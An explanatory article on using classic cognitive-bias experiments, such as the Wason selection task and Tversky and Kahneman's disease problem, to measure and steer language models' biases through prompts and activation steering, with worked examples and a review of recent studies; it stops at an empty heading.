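# Cognitive biases as a test of steering language models: confirmation bias, framing effects and the Wason selection task

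## What are the original experiments, and what does steering a model mean?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure in judgement from a correct or consistent answer. Many people, or one person on many occasions, err in the same direction when a question has a certain form, rather than making random slips. Since the 1960s, psychologists have developed short experiments that reveal these patterns. Each follows a standard design, usually called a paradigm, with fixed materials, procedure and scoring.

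Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers now give these models the same experiments, both to see whether the human patterns appear and to see whether those patterns can be changed. Steering a model means deliberately changing its behaviour by rewording its instructions or altering its internal calculations. Researchers want to know to what extent they can set a model's bias to a chosen level.

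Two biases come up repeatedly, and the classic experiment for each is short. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or recall evidence in ways that favour a belief or hypothesis. People show it when they defend a cherished opinion, but also when they test a rule about letters and numbers that they have just learned and have no stake in. A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by describing the same outcomes in different words.

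### The selection task

The English psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) describes the usual version. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces show A, K, 2 and 7. The experimenter states the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, then it has an even number on the other, and asks the participant which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true or false.

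The rule has the form "if P, then Q", where P stands for "a vowel" and Q for "an even number". Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other can make it false. So you can solve the puzzle by asking whether each card's hidden side could complete that combination.

- The A shows P. An odd number on the back would break the rule, so this card needs turning.
- The K shows not-P. The rule covers vowels only, and any number at all may sit behind a consonant. Turning the K is a waste of effort.
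- The 2 shows Q. With a vowel behind it, the card fits the rule. With a consonant behind it, the card falls outside the rule. It cannot be a counterexample either way, so it can stay where it is.
- The 7 shows not-Q. A vowel on the back would make exactly the forbidden pair, so this card needs turning too.

The correct cards are A and 7, or P and not-Q. Wason called the problem "deceptively easy", and according to the magazine Nautilus, more than 90 percent of his own subjects got it wrong. Most people see that they need to turn over the A, but many then either add the 2 or stop there, leaving out the 7.

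The table below gives three sets of results. The 1970 figures come from work by Wason and his student Philip Johnson-Laird, as quoted by Oaksford and Chater. The other two sets come from *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017), a meta-analysis that pools 104 experiments with abstract rules and reprints the full counts from one large experiment.

| Cards chosen | 1970 figures | 104 experiments pooled | One experiment, 351 people |
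|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q (A and 2) | 46% | 39% | 28% |
| P alone (A) | 33% | 36% | 26% |
| P, Q and not-Q (A, 2 and 7) | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| P and not-Q (A and 7, correct) | 4% | 19% | 6% |

Textbooks say that under about 10 percent of people solve an abstract version. The pooled column shows 19 percent, partly because Ragni and colleagues calculate the table's percentages only from people who made one of the four listed selections. In the experiment with 351 people, 138 chose some other combination, so the 20 correct solvers make up 6 percent of all participants but 9 percent of those counted in the table. If the other experiments left out the same share of people, the pooled figure would fall to 11 or 12 percent, so "under 10 percent" is perhaps a little low as an average. The type of error is much more consistent than its exact rate, with either P and Q or P alone the most common selection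 in every column.

Wason saw the choice of the 2 as confirmation bias, since turning it over can reveal a card that fits the rule but never one that breaks it. Others disagree about what the task measures. Oaksford and Chater, for example, argue that turning the 2 can be a sensible way to gather information. People also do far better when the rule concerns something like under-age drinking.

### The disease problem

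In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it.

One group of 152 students read the options described in terms of lives saved. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Under Program B, there is a one-third probability that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds probability that nobody will. In this group, 72 percent chose A, the sure option, over the gamble.

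A separate group of 155 students read the same story with the outcomes stated as deaths. Under Program C, "400 people will die". Under Program D, there is a one-third probability that nobody will die and a two-thirds probability that 600 will. In this group, 22 percent chose the sure option and 78 percent chose the gamble.

If 200 out of 600 people live, then 400 die, so A and C are the same programme described in two ways, as are B and D. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (one third of 600), so neither option has a better expected outcome. A person could defend choosing the sure thing or the gamble, depending on how cautious they are, but it is hard to defend switching between them because the outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved. Tversky and Kahneman compare this reversal to two mountains whose relative heights seem to swap when the viewer moves. They found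 the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, and they attribute it to people's different attitudes to risk when they think about gains and about losses.

Each student saw only one version, so the experiment measured the framing effect between groups, as a drop of 50 percentage points in the share choosing the sure option. It could not show which students would have switched. With a language model, an experimenter can put both versions to the same model in separate conversations, so that neither answer affects the other.

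The selection task has a correct answer, whereas answers to the disease problem can only be judged by whether they agree across its two versions. This difference matters for language models because researchers define bias in both ways. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of bias tests for language models, defines it as a systematic, reproducible deviation from the correct answer in tasks where that answer can be computed. Taken literally, this definition excludes the disease problem. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025), a toolkit for adjusting the biases of simulated people, uses a looser definition, in which a bias is any pattern of responses that a validated experiment identifies. It adds that a model can reproduce the pattern without having anything inside it that corresponds to the human bias, and *CogBias* includes a similar disclaimer. This seems right, so the statement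 that a model "has a framing effect" should be read as a claim only about its answers.

### How a model turns a question into an answer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the end of the text it computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. Suppose a researcher gives it the first version of the disease problem and asks for a single letter in reply. Then two of those many scores are of interest, the score z_A for the letter A and the score z_B for the letter B. A formula with the name softmax turns them into probabilities:

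p(A) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B))

With scores of 2 and 1, e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so p(A) is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 percent. Anyone who has the model's files can get this number directly. It is close to the 72 percent from the classroom, but it is one model's probability of choosing A, whereas the classroom figure is a share of 152 people. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet may not release the scores, in which case a researcher has to ask the question repeatedly and count the answers. Liu and colleagues ask such models each question ten times, which gives a rather coarse estimate for any single question.

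The model turns text into scores through a stack of layers. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer updates these vectors, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and passes them to the next layer. The vectors at each stage are the model's activations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and Huang and colleagues record its activations in all of them at the last token of the prompt. This is the natural position to record because the model computes its scores for the next token from the last token's vector after the top layer.

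The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to the vectors it receives. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next, whereas activations differ for every text.

A researcher can change a model's answers through its prompt, its activations or its weights. Prompting is the easiest method, since the researcher can tell any model that accepts instructions to pretend it has a certain bias, but small changes of wording can produce large and unpredictable changes in the result. Changing the activations alters the model's computation while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. This requires access to the model's internals, so Huang and colleagues could not try it on proprietary systems such as GPT-4 and Claude. Changing the weights means training the model further, for instance on examples of biased answers, and the effect persists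 in every conversation until someone reverses it.

### Adding a direction to the activations

The basic equation of activation steering is short:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the activation vector at some layer, and v is the steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with more of the behaviour. The control coefficient λ sets how strongly to push, towards the behaviour if λ is positive and away from it if λ is negative. The new vector h′ replaces h as the input to the next layer.

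Suppose a toy model's activations have only two numbers, which serve directly as the scores for two answers to the selection task. The first is the score for "A and 2", a common wrong answer, and the second is the score for "A and 7", the correct answer. If the activations h are (2, 1), the model gives the wrong answer with a probability of 73 percent. The vector v = (1, −1) points towards the wrong answer. Adding λv to h with λ = −0.5 gives (2, 1) + (−0.5, 0.5) = (1.5, 1.5), which makes the two answers equally likely.

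| λ | h′ | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 95% |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 0.5) | 88% |
| 0 | (2, 1) | 73% |
| −0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 50% |
| −1 | (1, 2) | 27% |
| −1.5 | (0.5, 2.5) | 12% |

Even in this tiny case, equal changes in λ do not produce equal changes in behaviour. Going from 0 to −0.5 lowers the error rate by 23 percentage points, while going from 1 to 0.5 lowers it by only 7. Someone who wanted the model to err 60 percent of the time would have to calculate that λ should be about −0.3. Nobody can do that calculation on paper for a real model, because the vectors have thousands of entries, no single entry is the score for an answer, and all the later layers transform the altered vector. The only way to learn what a given λ does is to run the experiment again with that value.

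Liu and colleagues write the equation with a plus sign because they want to move a bias in both directions. Huang and colleagues write h′ = h − αv because their v points towards the bias and they want to reduce it. The operation is the same, with λ = −α.

### Where the direction comes from

To find v, researchers run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in the bias and in as little else as possible. For biases of judgement, Huang and colleagues put a line of guidance in front of each task. In one prompt of the pair, the guidance describes prior examples of similar situations as reliable indicators of future performance. In its partner, the guidance warns that they are no such thing. The task that follows is identical. They collect between 214 and 3,000 pairs for each family of biases, average the activations under each kind of prompt, and subtract:

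v = (average h under biased prompts) − (average h under control prompts)

In the toy model, suppose two biased prompts give the activations (3, 1) and (2, 0), which average (2.5, 0.5), and their two control prompts give (2, 2) and (1, 1), which average (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting the control average from the biased average gives (1, −1), the steering vector from the table above. Anything the two prompts in a pair share, such as the topic and question format, contributes equally to both averages and cancels out.

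Anything else that differs between them does not cancel, which can lead to mistakes. One way to check is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property off a model's activations. For the four toy activations, a very crude probe that subtracts the second number from the first and labels the prompt "biased" if the result is above 1 sorts all four correctly. Real probes apply the same principle to thousands of numbers, usually with logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each number. The researcher then tests the probe on examples that weren't used to train it.

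A high score on that test can still be misleading. In their first attempt, Huang and colleagues opened the control prompts, but not the biased ones, with an instruction to think carefully and rely on objective facts. The probes reached more than 99 percent accuracy, but further analysis showed that they had learned to detect whether a prompt contained an instruction. They could do this even in the early layers, where the model has hardly begun to process meaning. Huang and colleagues fixed this problem by using the matched pairs of guidance. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B (an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba) then reached between 93.9 and 99.8 percent, depending on the family of biases. The test did not include confirmation bias. The labels also still record which guidance the prompt contained, so the results show that the probes can distinguish a recommendation to trust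 a shortcut from a warning about it, but not that they can detect when the model is about to give a biased answer.

Liu and colleagues describe a related problem. Many models have had safety training and may refuse when a prompt tells them outright to be biased. If they do, the subtraction yields a direction for refusing.

A probe also only reads the model's activations, so it can find information there that the model doesn't use in its answer. To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, one has to add it to the activations or subtract it and see whether the answers change.

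### Measuring, reducing and setting

Measuring a bias requires a comparison but no change to the model. Huang and colleagues give the model every test item twice, once with the feature that is supposed to trigger the bias and once without, and measure the difference between the two responses. For a framing effect, the comparison is between the two wordings, and a researcher who looks at only one of them can be badly misled. In the toy model, the two numbers can now be the scores for the sure option and the gamble. If the "saved" wording gives (2, 1) and the "die" wording gives (1, 2), the model takes the sure option 73 percent of the time under the first wording and 27 percent under the second, a gap of 46 points. Adding (0.5, −0.5) to both pairs of scores raises these figures to 88 and 50 percent. The model is now more cautious under both wordings, but the gap is still 38 points, so most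 of the framing effect remains.

Researchers who want to reduce a bias don't have to set a target level in advance, because lower is better. Their main worry is damaging the model's other abilities. Huang and colleagues aim to reduce bias, and they run 25 unrelated tests on their steered models to check for such damage.

Setting a bias to a chosen level requires more than reducing it. Liu and colleagues want to build simulated people for social science, and a simulated person with no biases would be unrealistic. Their example is a researcher who asks for a moderate framing effect, 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. The method must be able to raise the bias as well as lower it, and to reach the levels in between. The value of λ that produced 2.6 on one set of questions should also produce a similar score on another. A method that reliably cuts a bias by a third could be enough for Huang and colleagues,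 but it might not give this researcher the level requested.

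## Why use human biases to test control over a model?

Activation steering applies to any behaviour that has a direction in activation space. Liu and colleagues list personality, preferences and harmlessness among the earlier targets of such methods. Politeness could be another, but changes in it would be hard to measure. Adding a "polite" vector to the activations would produce more thanks and apologies, but a reply with four apologies isn't obviously twice as polite as a reply with two, and there is no agreed zero point or standard set of situations to test. Asking a model to be "very" or "moderately" polite doesn't help much, because models respond to such adverbs inconsistently.

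Psychologists have already done most of the work needed to measure cognitive biases. That work is comparable to building a politeness scale, which a lab could do by having people rate thousands of replies.

### What the classic experiments provide

The materials and scoring are published, so two labs can give different models the same disease problem and compare results. Liu and colleagues chose the experiments in CoBRA for their historical importance, their record of replication and how well they convert to text.

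A fixed design can also generate new questions. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) wrote templates for 30 biases and had OpenAI's GPT-4o fill in the gaps to suit 200 management decisions. They made five versions for each pairing of bias and decision, and gave the resulting 30,000 tests to 20 models. They checked 300 tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

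Every test pairs a control version with one that contains a trigger for the bias. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number shifts a later estimate. To test for it, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who is allocating a budget to promote a new service package on social media. The control version asks only what percentage to allocate. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 percent. A program picked 87, which carries no information about what the promotion needs, so a model that allocates more in this version than in the control shows anchoring.

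Malberg and colleagues convert the two answers, a₁ and a₂, into a score between −1 and 1. In its most common form the score is

m = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where k is 1 or −1 and corrects for the order of the options. If a model answers 6 on a seven-point scale in one version and 3 in the other, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. The division by the larger answer has an odd consequence. Answers of 4 and 1 score 0.75, while answers of 7 and 4 score only 0.43, although the gap is three points in both cases. The scores are good for telling whether a bias is present and which way it runs, but a score of 0.4 doesn't mean 40 percent of the human effect.

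The original experiments also predict which way people will err, so they can be used to distinguish bias from inconsistency. Malberg and colleagues ran the same tests on a program that answers at random. Its two answers usually differed, and the average size of its score, ignoring the sign, was 0.54, higher than for any of the 20 models. With the signs included, its scores averaged roughly zero, while the models averaged 0.41 on the framing effect, so the models' answers moved mostly in the predicted direction.

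Counting all wrong answers can give a very different result from counting only those that show the human bias. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2023 on twelve reasoning tasks, repeating each task ten times. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, answered incorrectly 77.5 percent of the time, but only 16.7 percent of its responses contained the typical human error. Its other mistakes included faulty arithmetic and broken logic. Steering that only damaged a model could produce many such mistakes without increasing the bias.

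A low bias score can also mislead. The smallest model in Malberg and colleagues' study, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, seemed surprisingly unbiased but failed to choose any option in a third of the tests.

Human results give researchers a target. A simulated class of Tversky and Kahneman's students, for example, should show a framing effect of about 50 percentage points. But that figure applies to the original materials and can't be used to predict how people would divide a telecommunications budget, and Malberg and colleagues compare their models with random answers rather than with people. CoBRA's adaptation of the disease problem puts the "saved" and "dying" descriptions side by side in one question, so its scores don't correspond to the students' percentages either. A researcher can specify a bias level of 2.6 on CoBRA's scale, but would need new data from people to know how human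 that level is.

The last advantage is that bias can be measured by degree. A model's probability of giving a wrong answer can rise or fall gradually, and CoBRA offers five options that run from the most to the least biased. Unlike a test that only records whether a bias is present, these measures can show that a steering vector has removed half of an effect, or that it does nothing until λ reaches some value and then changes the responses abruptly.

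### Removing a bias and reproducing it

The people who use these tests want opposite things from them. Let b be the bias that a test measures and b* the level that the researcher wants. The steering error is the distance between them:

error = |b − b*|

In work on reliability, b* is zero, while in social simulation it is the level of bias the simulated person should have. Suppose a model's preference for the sure option drops by 46 points between the two wordings of the disease problem, and steering cuts this drop to 5 points. The error falls from 46 points to 5 if the goal is reliable advice, but rises from 4 to 45 if the goal is to reproduce the 50-point drop among Tversky and Kahneman's students.

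The case for removing biases is that people consult models about decisions, and a recommendation shouldn't depend on an irrelevant number or a choice of words. Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases they tested in at least some of the 20 models, with no clear relation between a model's bias and its size or general ability. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected over 2.8 million responses from 45 models to variations on 220 scenarios they wrote with psychologists. Models above 32 billion parameters showed less bias in 39.5 percent of cases. More detailed prompts reduced most of the eight biases, by up to 14.9 percent, but worsened one, overattribution, by up to 8.8 percent. Across both studies, greater size did not reliably reduce bias in the models tested. Neither study covers the systems of late 2026, so they don't show whether newer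 models still have these problems.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, proposed the Turing Experiment, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a study with a whole sample of people, rather than whether a machine can pass for one person, as in Alan Turing's original test. They created participants by changing only the title and surname in the prompt, which gave them 1,000 names such as Ms. Huang and Mr. Wagner. They refined the prompts by checking how often the model gave a valid answer, without looking at the experimental results, so that they would not tune the prompts until the expected finding appeared.

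One of their experiments used the ultimatum game. A proposer receives $10 and offers part of it to a responder, who can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject unfair ones. The largest of the five GPT models in this experiment came close to the human pattern, almost always accepting half or more and rarely accepting $1 or nothing. The smallest accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer.

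Matching an average isn't enough to simulate a population, because people differ from one another in fairly stable ways. Aher and colleagues found that pairs of names with a high chance of acceptance at one offer also tended to have one at neighbouring offers, with correlations above 0.9 among offers of $1 to $4. So the variation was more than random noise, though it was not necessarily realistic. In the simulation, men accepted an offer of $2 from a woman about 60 percent of the time, and women accepted the same offer from a man about 20 percent of the time. Human studies have also found gender differences in this game, but not consistently, and the simulated gap may reflect the model's training text more than real differences between men and women.

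The experiment that failed shows most clearly how the two aims conflict. When many people estimate a quantity, their errors tend to cancel out. In 1907 Francis Galton reported 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The middle half of the guesses covered a range of 74 pounds, yet the median was only 9 pounds off. Aher and colleagues tried to recreate this effect by asking simulated participants general-knowledge questions, such as the melting point of aluminium. With the newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of the participants gave exactly the right figure, 660 degrees Celsius, so there were few errors to cancel out.

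They called this problem "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suggested that training for truthfulness may have caused it, since the older models didn't have it. The same behaviour is useful in a model meant to answer questions correctly, but a science tutor built on such a model could explain melting points well and still be bad at predicting which ones its pupils don't know.

### Bias as social intelligence

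Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, treating biased answers as a sign of social intelligence. They drew on the argument of some researchers in evolutionary psychology that irrationality helps people get along with others. Their framework, CogMir, adapts experiments on seven biases and applies them to seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The other people in the experiments are simulated and give scripted answers. Xuan Liu and Haoyang Shang co-wrote both this paper and CoBRA.

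One of the seven is Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer before they answer themselves. CogMir uses 100 questions that the models answer reliably and 100 that they can't know the answer to, such as the weather on a certain day in 2027. GPT-4 never followed the group when seven simulated participants all gave the wrong answer to a question it knew. On the unknown questions, it followed the group 99.9 percent of the time.

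Liu and colleagues use Asch's human conformity rate of 36 percent as their threshold and conclude that the models, averaged over the scenarios, conform about as much as humans do. This seems too generous, because GPT-4's average of about 50 percent over those two conditions looks moderately human only because it never conforms in one and nearly always conforms in the other. Following the group is also not much of an error when its answers are the only information available.

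Another of the models, Mixtral-8x7b, shows that a match with a human figure can be accidental. It followed a unanimous wrong majority on 1 percent of the known questions. When one member of the group gave the right answer instead, the rate rose to 36.2 percent, almost exactly Asch's figure. That rise is the opposite of what happens with people, who conform less when one member of the group dissents.

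CogMir's test of confirmation bias is closer to a test of anchoring than of seeking evidence for a belief. It first gives the model an absurdly high price for an ordinary item, such as $1,000 for a cup, and then has it choose between lower offers, such as $50 and $250. All seven models scored between 98.9 and 100 percent, which leaves almost no room to measure an increase and hardly any differences between models to compare. The bias is therefore of little use as a target for steering until something lowers it.

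### Has the model read the experiment before?

The main objection to all these tests is that the experiments are famous. Models are trained on text that describes the disease problem, the four cards and the usual results. Aher and colleagues concede that their models had almost certainly been trained on accounts of the experiments they used. A model may therefore answer from memory, which can distort its score in either direction. A model that has memorized the solution to the selection task will look less biased than its reasoning is, while one that has memorized what most people choose may imitate a typical participant and look more biased.

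One rough check is whether a model names the problem. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study, the models named only two puzzles. The one they named most often was the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, sees the host open another to reveal a goat, and must decide whether to switch. GPT-4 named it in nine runs out of ten, GPT-3.5 in four, the largest Llama 2 in all ten and Claude 2 in none. Google's Bard also named the Linda problem, a well-known question about probability, every time. No model named the selection task.

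This is weak evidence that the other tasks were unfamiliar, because a model can draw on its training data without mentioning the source. The models in the study generally did better on the classic wording of these problems, whereas people do better on versions with extra context or a clearer presentation. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the classic wording was probably in the models' training data. Familiarity didn't guarantee a correct answer, though, and the same model often answered the same task differently from one run to the next.

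A preprint from August 2026, which has not been peer-reviewed, describes an attempt to vary recognition deliberately. In some trials the prompt named the classic experiment, and in others it presented the same task as routine work. The scenario was either the textbook one or an invented one with the same structure. The released data contain 41,904 trials. For the framing effect, the only model was gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and its preference for the sure option dropped by the following amounts between the two wordings:

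| | Textbook disease scenario | Invented scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment not named | 2 points | 2 points |
| Experiment named | 62 points | 79 points |

So this model showed almost no framing effect until the prompt mentioned framing, and then it showed a larger one than Tversky and Kahneman's students did. Conformity followed a similar pattern in gpt-oss-120B, which never gave in to the group on Asch's task when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but gave in 83 percent of the time when it did. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, stayed below 1 percent either way. Naming the experiment made little difference to anchoring. The sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent, was practically absent in every condition.

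On this basis the preprint argues against using a single score for a model's susceptibility to bias. It proposes "replication profiles", which record each effect's direction, its size compared with the human result and the conditions under which it appears. The evidence is limited, since four of the five completed experiments used only one model and the framing results rest on one textbook scenario and one invented one. The name of an experiment may also act as an instruction, so that the model behaves as the label suggests without recognising the experiment. Giving the wrong label on purpose would help to distinguish recognition from following instructions, but the preprint reports no such trial. Still, the recommendation is sensible, because a single score, such as the textbook scenario's average of 32, would not show that a few words in the prompt turn the effect on and off.

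Steering by prompt is especially prone to this problem. CoBRA prompts the model to pretend it has a named bias, much as the preprint's prompts name the experiment, so the resulting score may partly reflect how well the model can act out a familiar finding. A social scientist might accept that if the model also shows the bias in situations that don't resemble the experiment. The score is less useful for judging a model's ordinary advice, since people who ask for advice don't usually name a bias in their prompts.

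### New content, new numbers and reversed answers

Changing the story while keeping its structure makes it harder for a model to repeat a passage it has memorised. Aher and colleagues wrote new general-knowledge questions, 24 original sentences for a grammar experiment and a new scenario to accompany Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a stranger. In the preprint, the Llama model with 70 billion parameters was given the experiment's name and an instruction to be agreeable. It followed the group in 46 percent of trials on Asch's original task. The rate fell to 4 percent when strings of invented symbols replaced the lines, which suggests the model remembered the original experiment.

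The framing effect in gpt-oss-120B instead grew on invented content, which memorised percentages can't explain. But the model could still have learned the general pattern that people avoid risk when they read about gains and take risks when they read about losses. Invented content may also change the task itself. In the preprint's anchoring tests, the anchor had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers about facts it could recall, but the model almost copied the anchor when the question was about an invented quantity. The anchor was the only number available in the second case, so using it may have been reasonable.

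Changing the numbers rules out only a stock answer tied to the familiar figures. The two options should still have the same average outcome, as in the original. If the disease threatens 900 people, for example, the sure programme should save 300 and the gamble should keep its one-third chance of saving everyone. If the sure programme saved only 250, the gamble would save 50 more people on average, and a model could reasonably choose it under both wordings, which would spoil the comparison. Even with well-chosen numbers, the problem is still recognisable, so a model that has learned the experiment's expected result can still reproduce it.

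"Reversing the answers" can mean reversing the order of the options. Malberg and colleagues did this in half of their tests to separate a preference for an option's content from a preference for its position, which is common in models. In CogMir's known questions, the correct answer is always A and the misleading group chooses B, so a model that tends to choose A regardless of content appears to resist social pressure. Shuffling the options would expose this habit but not memorisation, because a model that had memorised the content of the right answer would choose it in any position.

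A stricter test changes which answer is correct. In the selection task, the cards can stay A, K, 2 and 7 while the rule becomes "if a card has a vowel on one side, then it has an odd number on the other". Now the 2 could have a vowel on its other side and break the rule, but the 7 can't break it, so the correct cards are A and 2, which was the most common wrong answer to the original version. A model that recites "A and 7" will fail, and one that solves both versions has learned more than which two cards to name. It may have learned the method from a textbook explanation. That isn't a defect for someone who only wants correct answers, but it brings back the hyper-accuracy problem for someone who wants to simulate Wason's participants.

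## What does the Wason selection task show about people and about models?

The standard version of the task can't show whether people choose the 2 because they look for cases that fit the rule, as Wason thought, or because the rule mentions even numbers. Someone who skimmed the rule, noticed "vowel" and "even number", and turned over one of each would make the same choice without trying to confirm anything. Anyone who uses this task to claim that they turned a model's confirmation bias up or down therefore has to show that they didn't just change how often the model picks the cards the rule mentions.

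### Confirming a rule or matching its words

The British psychologist Jonathan Evans separated the two explanations by adding the word "not" to the rule. A simpler rule, for the cards A, K, 3 and 7, is "if there is an A on one side, then there is a 3 on the other". The correct cards to turn over are the A and the 7, and the common wrong answer is the A and the 3. If the rule becomes "if there is an A on one side, then there is not a 3 on the other", only a card with an A and a 3 can break it, so the correct cards are the A and the 3. A person trying to confirm this rule would turn over the A and the 7, because the 7 is not a 3 and so fits the "then" part.

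People still tend to choose the A and the 3, as Evans and Lynch reported in *Matching Bias in the Selection Task* (1973). Matching bias is the tendency to choose the cards that a rule names, whether or not the rule negates them. With the negated rule, it happens to produce the right answer, so people look more logical than they are.

Negating either part of the rule, or both, gives four versions:

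| Rule | Correct | Matching predicts | Confirmation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then 3 | A, 7 | A, 3 | A, 3 |
| If A, then not 3 | A, 3 | A, 3 | A, 7 |
| If not A, then 3 | K, 7 | A, 3 | K, 3 |
| If not A, then not 3 | K, 3 | A, 3 | K, 7 |

The first row is the textbook version and the only one where the two biases predict the same cards. In the second row, matching predicts the same cards as correct logic. The last two rows are the most useful because all three predictions differ.

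Studies of language models often ignore this dispute. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list the task under confirmation bias, as Wason did. Malberg and colleagues mention it as one way to test for confirmation bias but use a different test.

### Choosing cards for what they might reveal

In both explanations, choosing the A and the 3 is a mistake. Oaksford and Chater argue that it can be a good choice for someone who wants to learn as much as possible from each card. They call this theory optimal data selection.

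Suppose a person is undecided between two possibilities. Either the rule "if A, then 3" holds, or letters and numbers have nothing to do with each other, so that a 3 is as common behind an A as behind any other letter. The person gives each possibility a probability of one half. If p is the probability that the rule holds, the person's uncertainty, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

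The person's uncertainty equals 1 when p is one half and 0 when they are certain either way. The expected information gain from a card is their current uncertainty minus their average uncertainty after they turn it over.

Suppose also that 10 percent of the cards have an A (P(P) = 0.1) and that 20 percent of the cards without an A have a 3 (P(Q given not-P) = 0.2). The back of the A is certain to be a 3 if the rule holds, and has a 20 percent chance of being a 3 if there is no connection. So the person expects to see a 3 with a probability of (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. Seeing it would raise the probability of the rule to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Seeing a different number, which has a probability of 0.4, would show that the rule is false and leave no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, and the expected gain is 1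 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits.

The same calculation for the other cards gives these results:

| Card | What might be on the back | Chance if the rule holds | Chance if there is no connection | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (P) | a 3 | 100% | 20% | 0.61 bits |
| 3 (Q) | an A | 36% | 10% | 0.07 bits |
| 7 (not-Q) | an A | 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| K (not-P) | a 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 bits |

The larger a card's gain, the more often people choose it. The 7 could refute the rule, but As are so rare that its back will almost certainly show something else, as the person expected. For the same reason, nobody would test whether all ravens are black by inspecting every object that isn't black.

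This result depends on P and Q being rare. In the version with vowels and even numbers they aren't, because about one letter in five is a vowel and half of all whole numbers are even. With P(P) = 0.2 and P(Q given not-P) = 0.5, the even card yields only 0.02 bits and the odd card 0.11, so someone seeking information should prefer the 7 to the 2, which is also the logically correct choice. Oaksford and Chater reply that most of the properties people make rules about are rare, and people assume rarity by default. That seems plausible, but it would make choosing the 2 sensible in everyday life and still a poor choice for these cards. The calculation also treats the four cards as a sample from a larger set, whereas the experimenter usually states the rule about those four alone.

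Evans's negated rule doesn't distinguish matching from information-seeking, because an information-seeker would choose the same two cards, the A and the 3, as someone who overlooked the "not". Nearly every card satisfies "not a 3", so P(Q given not-P) might be 0.9. The A and the 3 would then each yield about 0.05 bits of information, and the 7 almost none.

### Why a rule about drinking is easier

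People do much better with some everyday rules. In a typical version, each card stands for a person in a bar, with their drink on one side and their age on the other. The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Most people correctly choose to turn over the beer and 16 cards, which are P and not-Q.

Seals and Shalin (2023), in *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*, put typical human accuracy at 10 to 20 percent for abstract rules and over 70 percent for the drinking rule. The second figure comes from Griggs and Cox's *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task* (1982). The effect was elusive because familiar content alone did not guarantee better performance. British participants in an earlier experiment were good at checking a rule about stamps on envelopes, but the same rule did not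 help Griggs and Cox's American students, who had never lived with one like it. Griggs and Cox suggested that people solve the drinking version by remembering how people break that rule.

Memory can't be the whole explanation. In *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas* (1985), Cheng and Holyoak gave people a rule with no familiar content, that to take action A one must first satisfy precondition P. About 61 percent solved the task with this rule, compared with 19 percent for a rule about letters and numbers. Cheng and Holyoak argued that people have learned a general pattern for permissions, which leads them to check anyone who acts and anyone who hasn't met the condition.

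Cosmides offered a narrower explanation in *The Logic of Social Exchange* (1989). She argued that people have an evolved ability to spot cheats, meaning those who take a benefit without paying its cost. Her best evidence comes from rules with the two halves swapped. For the rule "if a man has paid the cost, then he takes the benefit", the logically correct answer is to check the men who have paid and the men who haven't taken the benefit. People tend instead to check the men who have taken the benefit and the men who haven't paid, since either could be cheating.

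The drinking rule is deontic, meaning that it concerns what people must or may do, whereas the rule about letters and numbers is descriptive. In the drinking task, participants accept the rule and look for people who break it. A sixteen-year-old with a beer breaks the law, but the law still exists, so the improvement doesn't show that realistic content makes people better at testing whether a rule is true. Oaksford and Chater therefore explain these versions by the value of catching an offender rather than by information gain.

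### The early models

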